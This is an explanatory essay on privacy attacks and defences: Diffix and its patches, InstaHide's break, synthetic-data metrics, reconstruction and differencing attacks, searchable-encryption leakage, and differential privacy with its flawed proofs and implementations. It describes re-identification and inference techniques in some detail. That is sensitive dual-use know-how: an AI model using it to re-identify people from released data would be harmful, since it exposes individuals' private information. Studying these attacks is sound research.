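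Gadotti and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Diffix, which they built from its published description. On four datasets, they tried to infer a secret yes-or-no detail about 1,000 people and were right for 87% to 97% of them, using a median of 304 questions per person. A version of the attack that needed at most 32 questions was 92% accurate, but worked on only 55% of people. The attacker had to know between 6 and 40 other details about each person, depending on the dataset, which a colleague is more likely to know than a stranger.

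Diffix's designers acknowledged the first version of the attack but said that real datasets rarely met its conditions. Gadotti and colleagues replied that EU guidance on anonymisation requires protection against this kind of inference, whatever the dataset. A later version of their attack also checks whether its conditions hold. There would have been less to dispute in cryptography, where an attack on a cipher can count as a break even if nobody could carry it out.

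### Patches against automated attacks

Aircloak kept adding defences. One let analysts exclude a value, such as an age or a job, only if it was among the 200 most common in its column and belonged to at least ten people. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) tested the patched system with a program that finds attacks automatically.

The program generates thousands of practice databases in which the target's secret is "yes" or "no" at random. It asks each database the same 100 questions through Diffix and trains a simple statistical model to guess the secret from the answers. Then it replaces the least useful question with a random new one and repeats the process, 5,000 times for each combination of question types it tries. The table shows how often the resulting attacks were right; random guessing would be right half the time.

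| Dataset | Without the patches | Same attacks, patches added | New attacks found with the patches in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 80.9% | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| Census (US population survey) | 81.6% | 73.0% | 75.9% |
| Insurance | 85.4% | 82.5% | 84.1% |

The patches made the old attacks less accurate, but the program regained some accuracy by looking for new ones. For the insurance data, the patches made almost no difference. The attacker in this test had a copy of the software, a similar dataset and five details that together singled out the target, and was still wrong about one person in four or five on average. But some people were far more exposed than others, so the average can understate the risk to someone with an unusual record.

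By then, Diffix's designers had already moved to a much simpler version, Elm. In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022) admit that the earlier versions "failed to achieve widespread use". They blame the work of installing Diffix, the difficulty data protection officers had in evaluating it, and the restrictions on queries. The earlier versions could calculate sums, averages and medians and combine tables, but Elm only counts things in a single table. It also forbids filters, so analysts can no longer ask directly about people who meet a particular condition. They can still count women aged 37 by asking for a table of age by sex and reading one row, but Elm leaves out rows with too few people, and each extra column makes the groups smaller.

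Elm has a strict mode for analysts who might try to identify people and a looser one for analysts the data holder trusts. Francis and colleagues ran every attack they knew against Elm and say that no known set of questions defeats the strict mode. Two years later, Stevanoski and colleagues did not know of one either. They say that every known attack on earlier versions used filters, but that banning filters drastically reduces what Elm can do for general analysis. Francis and colleagues think Elm is still more useful than k-anonymity or differential privacy in most cases.

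Restricting the questions does not remove every danger. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, by Tiepelt, Hanisch and colleagues including Francis, presents attacks that exploit how an ordinary database runs a query. They work against any system that anonymises answers and relies on a standard database to calculate them. The earlier documentation for Diffix had not considered such attacks in scope.

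### Is Diffix like AES?

Francis compared Diffix to AES because both lack a proof of security and rely on surviving attack. The bounty worked much as he hoped. Outsiders attacked a published design, a scoring rule determined the winners, and Aircloak learned about a type of attack it had not considered.

Diffix did much worse under public attack than AES, however. By 2000, attackers had broken a version of Rijndael with seven of its ten rounds. The best published attack on all ten, with a 128-bit key, is less than four times faster than trying every key, which is far too slow for anyone to run. Cryptographers could therefore watch the attacks improve while the full cipher was still safe in practice. Diffix had no weaker version to give early warning. Both winning teams in 2018 succeeded against the version Aircloak was then offering for attack, and another team succeeded two years later.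 In this respect Diffix is more like FEAL, the Japanese cipher whose designers added rounds after each break.

The repairs also reduced usefulness more than repairs to a cipher do. A cipher designer who wants more security can add rounds, which makes the cipher slower but leaves it able to encrypt anything. Aircloak had to remove questions that its customers, who were analysts, might want to ask. Elm resembles AES more than its predecessors did, because it is simple enough for outsiders to study properly. But its designers made it simple by giving up much of the flexible analysis that Francis had presented as the purpose of anonymisation.

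### InstaHide and its challenge

InstaHide was designed to let a hospital, for example, train a neural network on patients' scans using someone else's computers without revealing the scans. It disguises each image while still allowing the network to learn from it. According to its designers' blog, Off the Convex Path, networks trained on disguised images were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and training took less than 5% more computing. The designers knew of no network trained with differential privacy that had passed 75%.

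To disguise a photograph of a cat, InstaHide blends it with another private picture and several public ones from the internet. The blend might be 30% the cat photograph, 25% the other private picture and 45% public pictures. InstaHide stores the brightness of each pixel as a number between −1 and 1 and flips the sign of each number at random, so the result looks like static. It repeats the process with new random choices each time the neural network goes through the training images. The designers thought an attacker would have to work out which public pictures were in the blend. With ten million public pictures and six pictures in each blend, they estimated this would take about 10^28 steps.

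InstaHide's designers published a challenge with 5,000 disguised images, made by blending 100 private images with public ones, six to a blend. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues solved it within about a week. Their attack, described in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020), did not need to identify the public images.

Their attack starts by ignoring the signs, which makes the random flipping useless. A neural network then compares pairs of disguised images and judges whether they contain the same private picture. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared each image with four others at once was right 96%. Each private picture appears in about 100 of the 5,000 images, so the attacker can sort the images into groups that share a picture. Finally, a computer looks for the 100 pictures that best fit all the blends. InstaHide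 makes this easier because it also blends the training labels, such as "cat" and "truck", and the blended labels reveal the proportions.

Each blend uses different public pictures, so they average out like random noise. Mixing in more makes them even more like random noise, which helps the attacker. The designers had recommended larger blends for better security, although these made the trained network less accurate.

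Training the first comparison network took about ten hours on a powerful graphics processor, and the rest of the attack took about another hour. A second attack exploited the program that chose the random signs. That program could start from only 2^32 states, so Carlini and colleagues tried them all, using 120 hours of ordinary processor time, and recovered the private pictures exactly. The designers admitted that they should have used a secure random number generator and promised to fix the mistake.

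Carlini and colleagues also proved that any disguise of this type must leak something. Suppose a network can learn many unrelated things from the disguised images, such as whether a picture shows an animal, was taken indoors or contains red. An attacker can train a separate network for each question and use the answers to tell which of two pictures is behind a disguised image. The attacker becomes more certain as the networks answer more questions and answer them more accurately. Carlini and colleagues say that a disguise might fail their test and still prevent an attacker from recovering the picture itself, but InstaHide failed the test and did not prevent recovery.

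### What had InstaHide promised?

In their reply on Off the Convex Path, the designers called the attack clever and impressive, but said that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", which also lacks a proof of security. They described it as a lightweight tool with no practical alternative, and argued that the attack was not a realistic threat because it took several hours on Google's computers to recover 100 images. They concluded that InstaHide offered moderate security, which might be enough for many uses.

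Carlini (2020) was scathing about InstaHide in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*. He calculated that the attack cost less than $20 in rented computing, whereas EFF's machine for breaking DES had cost $250,000. He said that the designers had mentioned the lower standard only after the attack. Their paper had called InstaHide private without defining the term, so nobody could have disproved the claim until they released the challenge four months later. InstaHide also lacked a security parameter, a setting that users can raise to make a scheme stronger, such as key length in RSA.

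Carlini also criticised a theorem in the InstaHide paper, which shows that some set of images would be hard to recover, but not that ordinary photographs would be. The knapsack cipher had the same weakness, because its keys were easy cases of a hard problem.

InstaHide's designers disputed how well the main attack had worked. They described the recovered pictures as vaguely correct, with unclear areas and shifted colours, while Carlini and colleagues called them nearly identical to the originals. But the designers had chosen the challenge themselves, and the attack on the random signs recovered every picture exactly. Bell Labs gave InstaHide second place in its annual prize about a month after the attack. Carlini later said the committee had known about the attack when it made the award.

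The designers suggested two uses that they thought were still safe. One was to train the network on public images first and use the private ones for only ten rounds of training, so that an attacker would see fewer disguised copies of each. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90% to 83%, and the designers said that Carlini's team had conceded that its attack probably would not work. The other was to disguise each image only once, when a trained network was classifying it. Carlini and colleagues can attack single images with a network that guesses the missing signs. When each blend contained four pictures, this attack identified all three public ones in 69% of cases, leaving a nearly perfect copy of the private one. But the attacker needs the full collection of public pictures, which the designers could keep secret.

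Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, tried to repair the original InstaHide with data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures in small ways such as flipping or cropping them. They found that this easily defeated the attack by Carlini and colleagues. They then broke the repaired version with a network that combines several disguised copies of a picture and cleans up the result. Carlini's complaint also applies to the repair, which came with no definition of what it was supposed to protect.

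### Synthetic data

A company that sells synthetic data trains a computer model on real records and uses it to generate artificial ones with similar patterns. If the model learns too much about particular people, especially unusual ones, an attacker may still be able to identify them, even though no row belongs to a real patient.

Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso tested synthetic data in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022). Their attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in the original data, which is sensitive if, say, the data came from an HIV clinic. The attacker generates many synthetic files from similar data, with and without the target's record, and trains a program to tell them apart. They found that synthetic data either failed to prevent such attacks or lost much of its usefulness. On balance it was no better than older methods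 of anonymisation. It was also less predictable, because nobody could tell in advance which patterns the synthetic data would keep and whom they would expose.

Sellers of artificial data often reassure customers with a privacy score based on distance. The software measures how close each artificial record is to the nearest real record in the training data, and compares this with the distances for real records that the model never saw. If the artificial records are no closer, the file passes. This test catches a model that copies everything, but it can miss one that copies a few people. If a model made 1,000 artificial patients and ten were exact copies of the most unusual real ones, a score based on the average distance or the fiftieth-closest record would hardly change.

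Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro showed in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2025) that the scores can help an attacker. The software calculates them from the real records, so someone who can generate new synthetic data and see its score can find out when a synthetic record matches a real one. Their attack recovered 78% to 100% of the unusual records in the training data. Training the model with differential privacy did not prevent this, because the score still used the real data directly.

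In the same year Zexi Yao, Nataša Krčo and colleagues published *The DCR Delusion*, named after the most common score, "distance to closest record". They tested older and newer generators and found that files could pass the distance tests and still be highly vulnerable to attacks that determine who was in the original data. The scores were a poor guide to the size of that risk. They recommend that sellers run those attacks themselves instead of measuring distances. That would be a better test, but it takes more computing, and a file that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the seller didn't try.

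NIST avoided the problem in its synthetic data contest. Francis notes that NIST accepted only methods with a proof of differential privacy, checked the proofs, and judged the entries on how useful their data were for machine learning.

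## Why can data release not use encryption's definition of security?

No useful data release can meet encryption's standard of security, which requires that an encrypted message give an attacker no new information. It seems natural to require the same of published data, and the statistician Tore Dalenius did so in 1977, five years before Goldwasser and Micali proposed semantic security for encryption. Semantic security gave cryptographers a definition precise enough to prove things about. Differential privacy did the same for data release decades later, which is why NIST could insist on proofs in its synthetic data contest.

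### The reader may be the attacker

Encryption can treat an officer and a spy differently because only the officer has the key. If a health ministry publishes the number of people with diabetes in each district, by age and sex, an epidemiologist can download the file, and so can an insurer looking for customers to turn away. Neither has a key, so blurring the figures enough to frustrate the insurer blurs them for the epidemiologist too. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, write that the legitimate user and the adversary "are one and the same". Ruiz (2017), in *A general cipher for individual data anonymization*, points out that even someone who is vetted before receiving the data can still become an attacker later.

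Better cryptography would not solve this. Cryptographers know how to let several people calculate a result together without showing one another their figures. Suppose two colleagues use such a method to find their average salary, and it comes to €45,000. Even if the method works perfectly, the one who earns €40,000 can work out from the average that the other earns €50,000.

### Terry Gross's height

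Dalenius wanted a statistical database to reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* (2011) compares this goal with semantic security. Both require that someone who sees the encrypted message or the published statistics gain no advantage over someone who has the same side information but does not see them.

Taken literally, the goal rules out learning anything from the data. In Dwork's example, someone believes that everybody has two left feet. A database shows them that almost everybody has one left foot and one right. They change their mind about every individual they know, but nobody would call that a breach of privacy.

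A data holder who allows general lessons like this one cannot always protect facts about individuals. Dwork and Naor show why with an example about the American radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her height is secret, but an attacker has heard she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little on its own. The attacker then learns from a database that the average Lithuanian woman is, say, 5 feet 6 inches tall, and so knows that Gross is 5 feet 4.

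If someone had sent the average as an encrypted message, the same remark would be useless to an eavesdropper, who could not read the average. But the database has to let its users read it. The disclosure would happen even if Gross were not in the database, so she could not have protected herself by refusing to take part.

### Published answers as a secret key

Dwork and Naor turned this story into a general proof. Suppose a hospital publishes eight counts that nobody could have predicted. Writing 1 for each odd count and 0 for each even one gives 10110010. An informant who has seen the hospital's records wants to expose a patient whose diagnosis has the code 01100001. The informant writes 0 where the two strings agree and 1 where they differ, and sends the attacker the result, 11010011.

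This note could stand for any diagnosis until the attacker gets the hospital's counts, reverses the comparison and reads the code. The informant has used a one-time pad, a cipher that gives perfect secrecy if the key is random and as long as the message. The published counts are the key, so every reader of the release has it.

Dwork and Naor allow for random errors added to the counts, which would change some from odd to even. Their informant uses an error-correcting code and adds a second string to the note, so that anyone with roughly the right answers can rebuild exactly the same key. The second string alone does not reveal the secret.

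The proof requires the published answers to be hard enough to guess. In the simpler version, where readers learn the answers exactly, the answers' unpredictability in bits must be at least three times the length of the secret, plus a margin. The attacker's chance of success with the release then exceeds the chance without it by at least 1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the secret in bits, γ is the chance that there is no secret of that length to expose, μ is the chance that someone could find one from the release without the note, and ε measures how far the key is from random. If ℓ = 8 and γ, μ and ε are each 1%, the gap is at least 96.6 percentage points.

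Public-key encryption relies on attackers having limited computing power, but that assumption would not help with data release. Once the informant has found a secret, the rest of the attack takes little computing.

A real attacker is unlikely to receive such a helpful hint. Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived" and say that people should not give up on limiting disclosure. But semantic security holds whatever hints an attacker receives, including malicious ones, and a useful data release cannot offer that guarantee.

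Data holders therefore have to decide what to let people learn from the data. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues don't count it as an attack when someone learns from a study that smoking causes cancer and concludes that a particular smoker is at risk. The study would have shown the same without that smoker's record.

### Subtraction

Some attacks need no informant. One is the differencing attack, the kind of subtraction that gave away a woman's salary in the university database. Dwork's example is a medical database known to include a Mr X. An attacker asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. If the answers are 212 and 211, Mr X has the trait.

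Encrypting the database would not stop the attack, because the attacker only uses correct answers to permitted questions.

The data holder could keep a record of past questions and refuse any that would complete such a pair. But if she refuses only when the answer would show that Mr X has the trait, the attacker can infer from her refusal that he has it. Checking every new question against all combinations of earlier ones also takes an impractical amount of computing.

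### How much error is enough?

Random errors in the answers make subtraction less reliable, but Cohen and Nissim's attack on Diffix succeeded despite them. Dinur and Nissim's more general result of 2003 shows how large the errors have to be. They imagined a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have HIV. An attacker can name any group, ask how many people in it have a 1, and receive a number close to the true count.

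Take four people, Ines, Jon, Kim and Lev, whose bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker asks four questions:

| Group | True count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 3.4 |
| Ines and Jon | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ines and Kim | 2 | 2.3 |
| Ines and Lev | 2 | 1.8 |

To find Ines's bit, the attacker adds the answers for the three pairs and subtracts the answer for all four. This counts her bit three times and subtracts it once, while everyone else's bits cancel out. Half the result is (0.6 + 2.3 + 1.8 − 3.4) / 2 = 0.65, which is nearer to 1 than to 0.

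For Jon, the attacker adds the answer for all four people to the answer for his pair and subtracts the answers for the other two pairs, which leaves Jon's bit counted twice. That gives (3.4 + 0.6 − 2.3 − 1.8) / 2 = −0.05, so his bit is 0. The same method gives 1.65 for Kim and 1.15 for Lev, so both their bits are 1. The attacker has recovered all four bits although every answer was wrong.

In 2008 Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin extended this method to any number of people. The attacker asks roughly two questions per person, and the estimate of each person's secret combines so many answers that most of the errors cancel. If every answer is within E of the truth, the attacker is wrong about at most 16E² people. With a million people and errors of up to 50, that is at most 40,000 mistakes, so the attacker learns at least 96% of the secrets.

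The square in that formula makes √n the important threshold, which is 1,000 for a million people. If errors are well below 1,000, the attacker learns nearly everything. At 1,000, the formula allows more mistakes than there are people, so it no longer guarantees that the attacker learns anything. Dinur and Nissim had reached the same threshold with randomly chosen groups. Their result holds whatever pattern the errors follow, and according to Dwork, a later attack works even if more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong.

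### More questions beat larger errors

An attacker who asks more questions can overcome errors larger than √n. At the extreme, suppose the attacker asks about every possible group and each answer is within E of the truth. The attacker lists every possible set of values for the secret bits, crosses out any that disagrees with an answer by more than E, and picks one of the rest. At least one always remains, because the true values are never crossed out.

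The list the attacker picks must be nearly right. Among the people whose true bit is 0, the true count is 0, so the published answer is at most E and a surviving list can contain at most 2E ones. Likewise, it can have at most 2E mistakes among the people whose true bit is 1. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 250 (2.5√n), the attacker still gets at least 90% of the bits right.

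This version would take 2^10,000 questions, so nobody could carry it out. But it rules out the "noisy table" that Dwork says statisticians often request, which they could use for any calculation they think of later. If such a table gave accurate answers to every question, an attacker could get them from the table too.

An attacker can work from published tables alone, without querying the database, because the tables contain many counts. Suppose an agency holds 20 yes-or-no facts about each of 1,000 people, such as whether they own a car, and publishes a table of HIV status against each pair of those facts. That makes 190 tables of eight counts each, or 1,520 counts in all. Dwork and colleagues report that attacks on such tables become possible once the number of counts exceeds a fixed multiple of the number of people, if the counts are accurate enough and the attacker knows the other facts.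 The US Census Bureau later tried a reconstruction attack on its own published tables.

An attacker may still be able to work out who is in the data when the errors are large enough to prevent reconstruction. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker who had a person's DNA could use a medical study's published frequencies of genetic variants to tell whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then restricted access to such statistics in the studies they funded.

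### What extra protection costs

Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key, and the recipient can still read the message exactly. But adding protection to released data makes the answers less accurate for everyone.

How much this matters depends on the size of the group a researcher wants to count. The table shows how an error of √n affects counts of half the people in a database and of one person in a thousand.

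| People in the database | √n | Error in a count of half of them | Error in a count of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 1,000% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.02% | 10% |

The errors in the first column are often acceptable. If the people in the database are a random sample of a much larger population, sampling already shifts such a count by an amount on the order of √n. Errors are a much bigger problem for a researcher studying a rare disease, who may not be able to tell whether anyone in the database has it.

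The data holder can avoid errors this large by answering fewer questions. Dwork says that errors below √n can protect people if the number of questions is small enough compared with the number of people. But each researcher's questions then reduce how many the data holder can safely answer for everyone else. An officer reading encrypted orders faces no similar limit, since receiving ten orders yesterday doesn't make today's harder to read.

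### Anonymisation as a cipher

Ruiz nevertheless describes anonymisation as a cipher, and his description shows how the two differ. He argues that every method of anonymising a table has the same effect as shuffling the values in each column and then making small changes that don't alter their rank order.

Suppose five people earn 21, 24, 30, 41 and 58 thousand euros, and a data holder adds random amounts to get 23, 20, 33, 52 and 49. The first two people have changed places in the ranking, and so have the last two. The data holder could have produced the same figures by swapping those salaries to get 24, 21, 30, 58 and 41, and then adjusting each one slightly. In Ruiz's cipher, the key is a separate set of such swaps for each column. The data holder can announce the method and keep the key secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended.

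If the data holder chooses every shuffle at random, the cipher is a one-time pad and in theory could give perfect secrecy. Ruiz calls this "a theoretical curiosum", partly because an attacker who identifies a single person in a table has already succeeded, whereas a codebreaker usually wants the whole message. Some of the attacker's guesses will be right by luck, because a random shuffle leaves an average of one value where it started, however many people there are.

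Second, random shuffles destroy the information that researchers want. If the data holder shuffles ages and salaries separately, the average age and average salary stay the same, but nobody can find out whether older people earn more. Shuffling ages and salaries together would preserve that relationship, but it would also keep every row intact, so anyone who knows a person's age could look for their salary as before. A useful key has to preserve some of the relationship without keeping every row intact, so it cannot be random.

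Ruiz's cipher is also weaker than the one-time pad because a shuffled column still contains every original value. If one salary in a small town's file is €4 million, anyone who knows who earns the most there learns that person's salary. Ruiz treats the small changes after the shuffle as unnecessary for protection, but shuffling alone does not protect this salary.

### Encryption that has to reveal something

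The missing key may not be the whole explanation, because some encryption has a key and still leaks information. A company may store its encrypted email with a cloud provider and keep the key to itself. With ordinary encryption, the provider cannot search the messages, so the company would have to download them all to find the few that mention a merger. Searchable encryption turns the word "merger" into a scrambled token. The provider matches the token against a scrambled index and returns the right messages without learning the word or reading the messages.

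In encrypted search, the provider still sees which messages it returned, their sizes and whether the same search token came up before. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) explains that a search can avoid almost all of this leakage, but only if its work grows in proportion to the size of the collection, which makes it too slow for large collections.

Under the usual security definition for searchable encryption, designers state what their scheme may reveal and prove that it reveals nothing more. Boldyreva, Gui and Warinschi (2024) object in *Understanding Leakage in Searchable Encryption* that such a proof does not show how much harm the permitted leakage can do. For example, the scheme SEAL has a valid proof, but Simon Oya and Florian Kerschbaum identified 23% of 500 test searches of 30,109 emails from the energy company Enron. They used approximate knowledge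 of the emails and of what people searched for.

An attacker can often match tokens to words by counting the emails each token returns. Suppose "invoice" usually appears in 12% of a company's emails and "merger" in 1%, and a third of the emails about mergers also mention invoices. If one token returns 120 of 1,000 emails, another returns ten, and three or four emails appear in both results, the attacker can guess both words. Mohammad Islam, Mehmet Kuzu and Murat Kantarcioglu published the first attack of this kind in 2012.

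These attacks were weaker than they appeared. In 2015 David Cash and colleagues found that the 2012 attack identified no searches when the attacker's sample of data was independent of the company's data. It worked only if the attacker already knew roughly 95% of the company's messages. Blackstone and colleagues tested that attack and a later one by Cash's team on words found in fewer than 20 Enron documents. Neither attack identified any searches, even when the attacker knew every document.

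Blackstone and colleagues then found better attacks. An attacker who knew 5% of the documents could identify at least a fifth of the searches for common words. One who could plant files in the collection, perhaps by sending the company emails, could identify a search with only 4 to 16 kilobytes of planted files. That attack also worked on systems that hide which documents they return, because it relied on the total size of the reply. But rare words remained hard to identify, and Blackstone and colleagues concluded that existing schemes could be good enough for some uses. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Kamara, Kati and colleagues (2021) found it hard to draw firm conclusions about how well such attacks work in practice.

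Companies are using these schemes anyway. Amazon's cloud business AWS has adopted searchable encryption, and the database company MongoDB released its own version in June 2022. *Security Analysis of MongoDB Queryable Encryption* (Gui, Paterson and Tang, 2023) presented attacks that exploited how MongoDB's version interacted with the database's existing logs.

The attacks have since spread to newer kinds of search. Many AI systems find documents by meaning. They represent each document as a list of numbers, called a vector, and documents about similar things have vectors that are close together. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) attacked encrypted versions of this search. Their attacker sees only the reference numbers of the records that each search returns. In one of their examples, five searches return records 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; 2, 3 and 4; 5, 6 and 7; and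 4, 5 and 6. Records 1 to 4 mostly appear together, and so do 5 to 7. If the attacker knows that record 2 is about cardiology, records 1, 3 and 4 probably are too.

When the subjects of 1% of the records were known, the attack labelled between 27.8% and 84.3% of records correctly across four test collections. It works only if the reference numbers stay the same from one search to the next, and some slower systems hide those numbers.

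Searchable encryption therefore has its own cycle of attacks and repairs, even though it has a key and often a proof of security. This suggests that attacks will continue whenever a system has to reveal something, whether or not the reader and the attacker are the same person. The key still makes it much easier to defend the data without losing accuracy. A cloud provider can pad its replies with dummy messages to hide how many real ones match a search, and the company can use its key to discard the dummies and read an exact answer. The epidemiologist has no key that would remove the errors from the ministry's figures.

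## Does differential privacy end the cycle?

Dalenius wanted published data to reveal nothing new about anyone, and Dwork and Naor proved that useful data cannot meet that standard. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a narrower goal, which became known as differential privacy. They compared a database containing a person's record with the same database without it. If every possible published result is almost equally likely either way, the person risks little by taking part.

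### How much can one record change?

A method M of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the published result falls in S, e is about 2.718, and ε is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10% more likely. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the record cannot make any result much less likely. The probabilities come from random choices that the data holder makes when calculating the result, so exact answers can never meet the definition. Many systems use a looser version with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit fails.

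The usual method for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The data holder adds a random number z from a distribution that peaks at zero, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Each step of 1 away from the peak divides the probability by e^ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, which moves the curve by at most one step, so no answer becomes more than e^ε times as likely. The most that one person can change a result is called its sensitivity. If the sensitivity is greater than 1, as in a total of salaries, the data holder has to spread the noise proportionally more widely.

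In the earlier example, an attacker found Mr X's sickle cell status by subtracting 211 from 212. This time the attacker knows that 211 other people in the database have the trait and thinks Mr X is as likely to have it as not. The data holder uses ε = 0.5, which gives a typical error of about 3, and publishes a count of 213.4. That is 2.4 away from 211 and 1.4 away from 212, so this answer is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if Mr X has the trait than if he doesn't. The attacker's odds that he has it rise from even to 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. No answer could raise the probability above that, and an answer below 211 would lower it to 38%.

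Each of ten such answers, with fresh noise, can multiply the odds by 1.65. The total ε is then 5, and the attacker's probability that Mr X has the trait can reach 99%. That would require all ten answers to be 212 or above, which happens about once in a thousand attempts when he does have the trait. Differential privacy limits the worst case, and most attackers will learn less.

### Privacy losses add up

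The ε values in that example add up under a general rule called composition. In its simplest form, given in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015), two releases from the same data with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The rule still holds if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A data holder can therefore fix a total, known as the privacy budget, and divide it among the questions. To answer ten counts with a budget of 0.5, she gives each an ε of 0.05, and the typical error grows from about 3 to 28.

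Some sets of questions cause less privacy loss than their number suggests. A table of how many people fall into each of eleven income bands answers eleven questions, but each person is in only one band. As Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, the data holder can therefore publish the whole table with the same privacy loss as a single count.

Further calculations on a differentially private result also cannot increase the privacy loss, because they do not use the original records. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani explain in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) that this holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and against attacks and side information that do not exist yet.

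These two properties deal with the attacks that defeated k-anonymity and its successors. A linkage attack is a form of later processing, since the attacker matches the release against other data, such as a voter list. The voter list may reveal plenty by itself, but the release can change the attacker's odds about whether a person's record is in the data by at most a factor of e^ε. For the same reason, Narayanan, Huey and Felten's worry that side information keeps growing is much less serious for differentially private releases.

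Composition applies to the man of 43 who visited a clinic and a hospital. If each had published its statistics with ε = 0.5, the total ε would be 1, and someone who combined the two releases could raise a 50% belief in a claim about him to at most 73%. This limit holds even if neither institution knows what the other published. However, nobody sets a budget for the patient across all institutions. If he appears in ten such releases, the total is 5 again.

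With ℓ-diversity or t-closeness, an attacker could succeed even when the data holder followed the rule exactly. Differential privacy prevents this as long as the mathematics is right, the program does what the mathematics assumes, and the total ε is small. Since 2011, researchers have found cases where each of these conditions failed.

### Wrong proofs

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of 10,000 symptoms affect more than 500 patients. Releasing all 10,000 counts would use up any reasonable privacy budget. The sparse vector technique instead reports only whether each count is above or below the threshold. The data holder adds noise once to the threshold and separately to each count. "Below" answers use no additional budget, however many there are, and the data holder stops after a fixed number, c, of "above" answers.

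Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six versions of the technique, including one of their own. Only theirs and the one in a 2014 textbook by Dwork and Aaron Roth were private as claimed. Another could have a privacy loss (1 + 6c)/4 times the advertised one, or about 75 times when c is 50. The other three had no finite ε. Researchers had already used some of the flawed versions for data mining and machine learning, and correct versions would have given significantly less accurate results.

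Lyu and colleagues also worked out how the mistake probably arose. If every answer is "below", removing one patient changes each count by at most 1, and moving the noisy threshold by 1 offsets all those changes at once. The noise on the threshold makes the shifted value almost as likely as the original, so thousands of "below" answers cause no more privacy loss than one. The same argument works if every answer is "above", with the threshold moving the other way. But real output contains both, and the threshold cannot move in both directions at once. People who missed this put no limit on the number of "above" answers, and one version also added no noise to the counts.

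Lyu and colleagues showed that the 2015 paper that first exposed errors in several of these versions also contained a wrong proof. Computers now help check the proofs. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) describes software that verified the technique after a programmer had added a few annotations, and *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents a machine-checked proof of one version. Elliptic-curve cryptography needs only a few methods, but Francis points out that there are now hundreds of differentially private ones, too many for anyone to scrutinise every proof.

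### Noise with missing numbers

In 2012 Ilya Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems then available to the public could be attacked through the way computers round numbers. His paper, *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, introduces the problem with a program that adds only even numbers as noise. If the published answer is 214, the true count must be even, so it is 212 and Mr X has the trait. Adding larger even numbers would not help.

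The real programs had a subtler form of this fault. A computer stores only some of the numbers between 0 and 1, and when it turns them into Laplace noise, some values come up too often and others never appear. Mironov gives an example with ε = 1/3 in which the true answer is either 0 or 1. Near 1.5, one storable number appears only if the true answer is 1, and the next one up appears only if it is 0. The two differ in about the sixteenth decimal place, but an attacker who sees either one knows the true answer for certain.

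Mironov proved that data holders can prevent this by rounding the noisy answer coarsely enough to remove the telltale digits. But *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes further rounding attacks, and others that measure how long a program takes to run. Some noise values may take longer to generate than others, so an attacker who times the program can estimate the noise and subtract it.

### Miscounted sensitivity

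The noise is also too small if the programmer underestimates how much one person can change a total. A car's mileage counter with only three digits goes from 999 to 000 after one more mile. Computers add whole numbers in much the same way, though with many more digits. If one extra person pushes a total past the maximum, the result changes by the full range of the counter, while the program adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Totals of decimal numbers have a similar problem because the computer rounds as it adds, and a small change in one record can make it round many later sums in the same direction.

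Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found mistakes of this kind in essentially all differential privacy libraries, including Google's and IBM's. In one experiment they ran a program with a claimed ε of 0.5 on two databases that differed in one record, and guessed each time which database had produced the answer. They guessed wrong in 3 of 20,000 runs. If ε had really been 0.5, they would have guessed wrong at least 38% of the time, or about 7,500 times.

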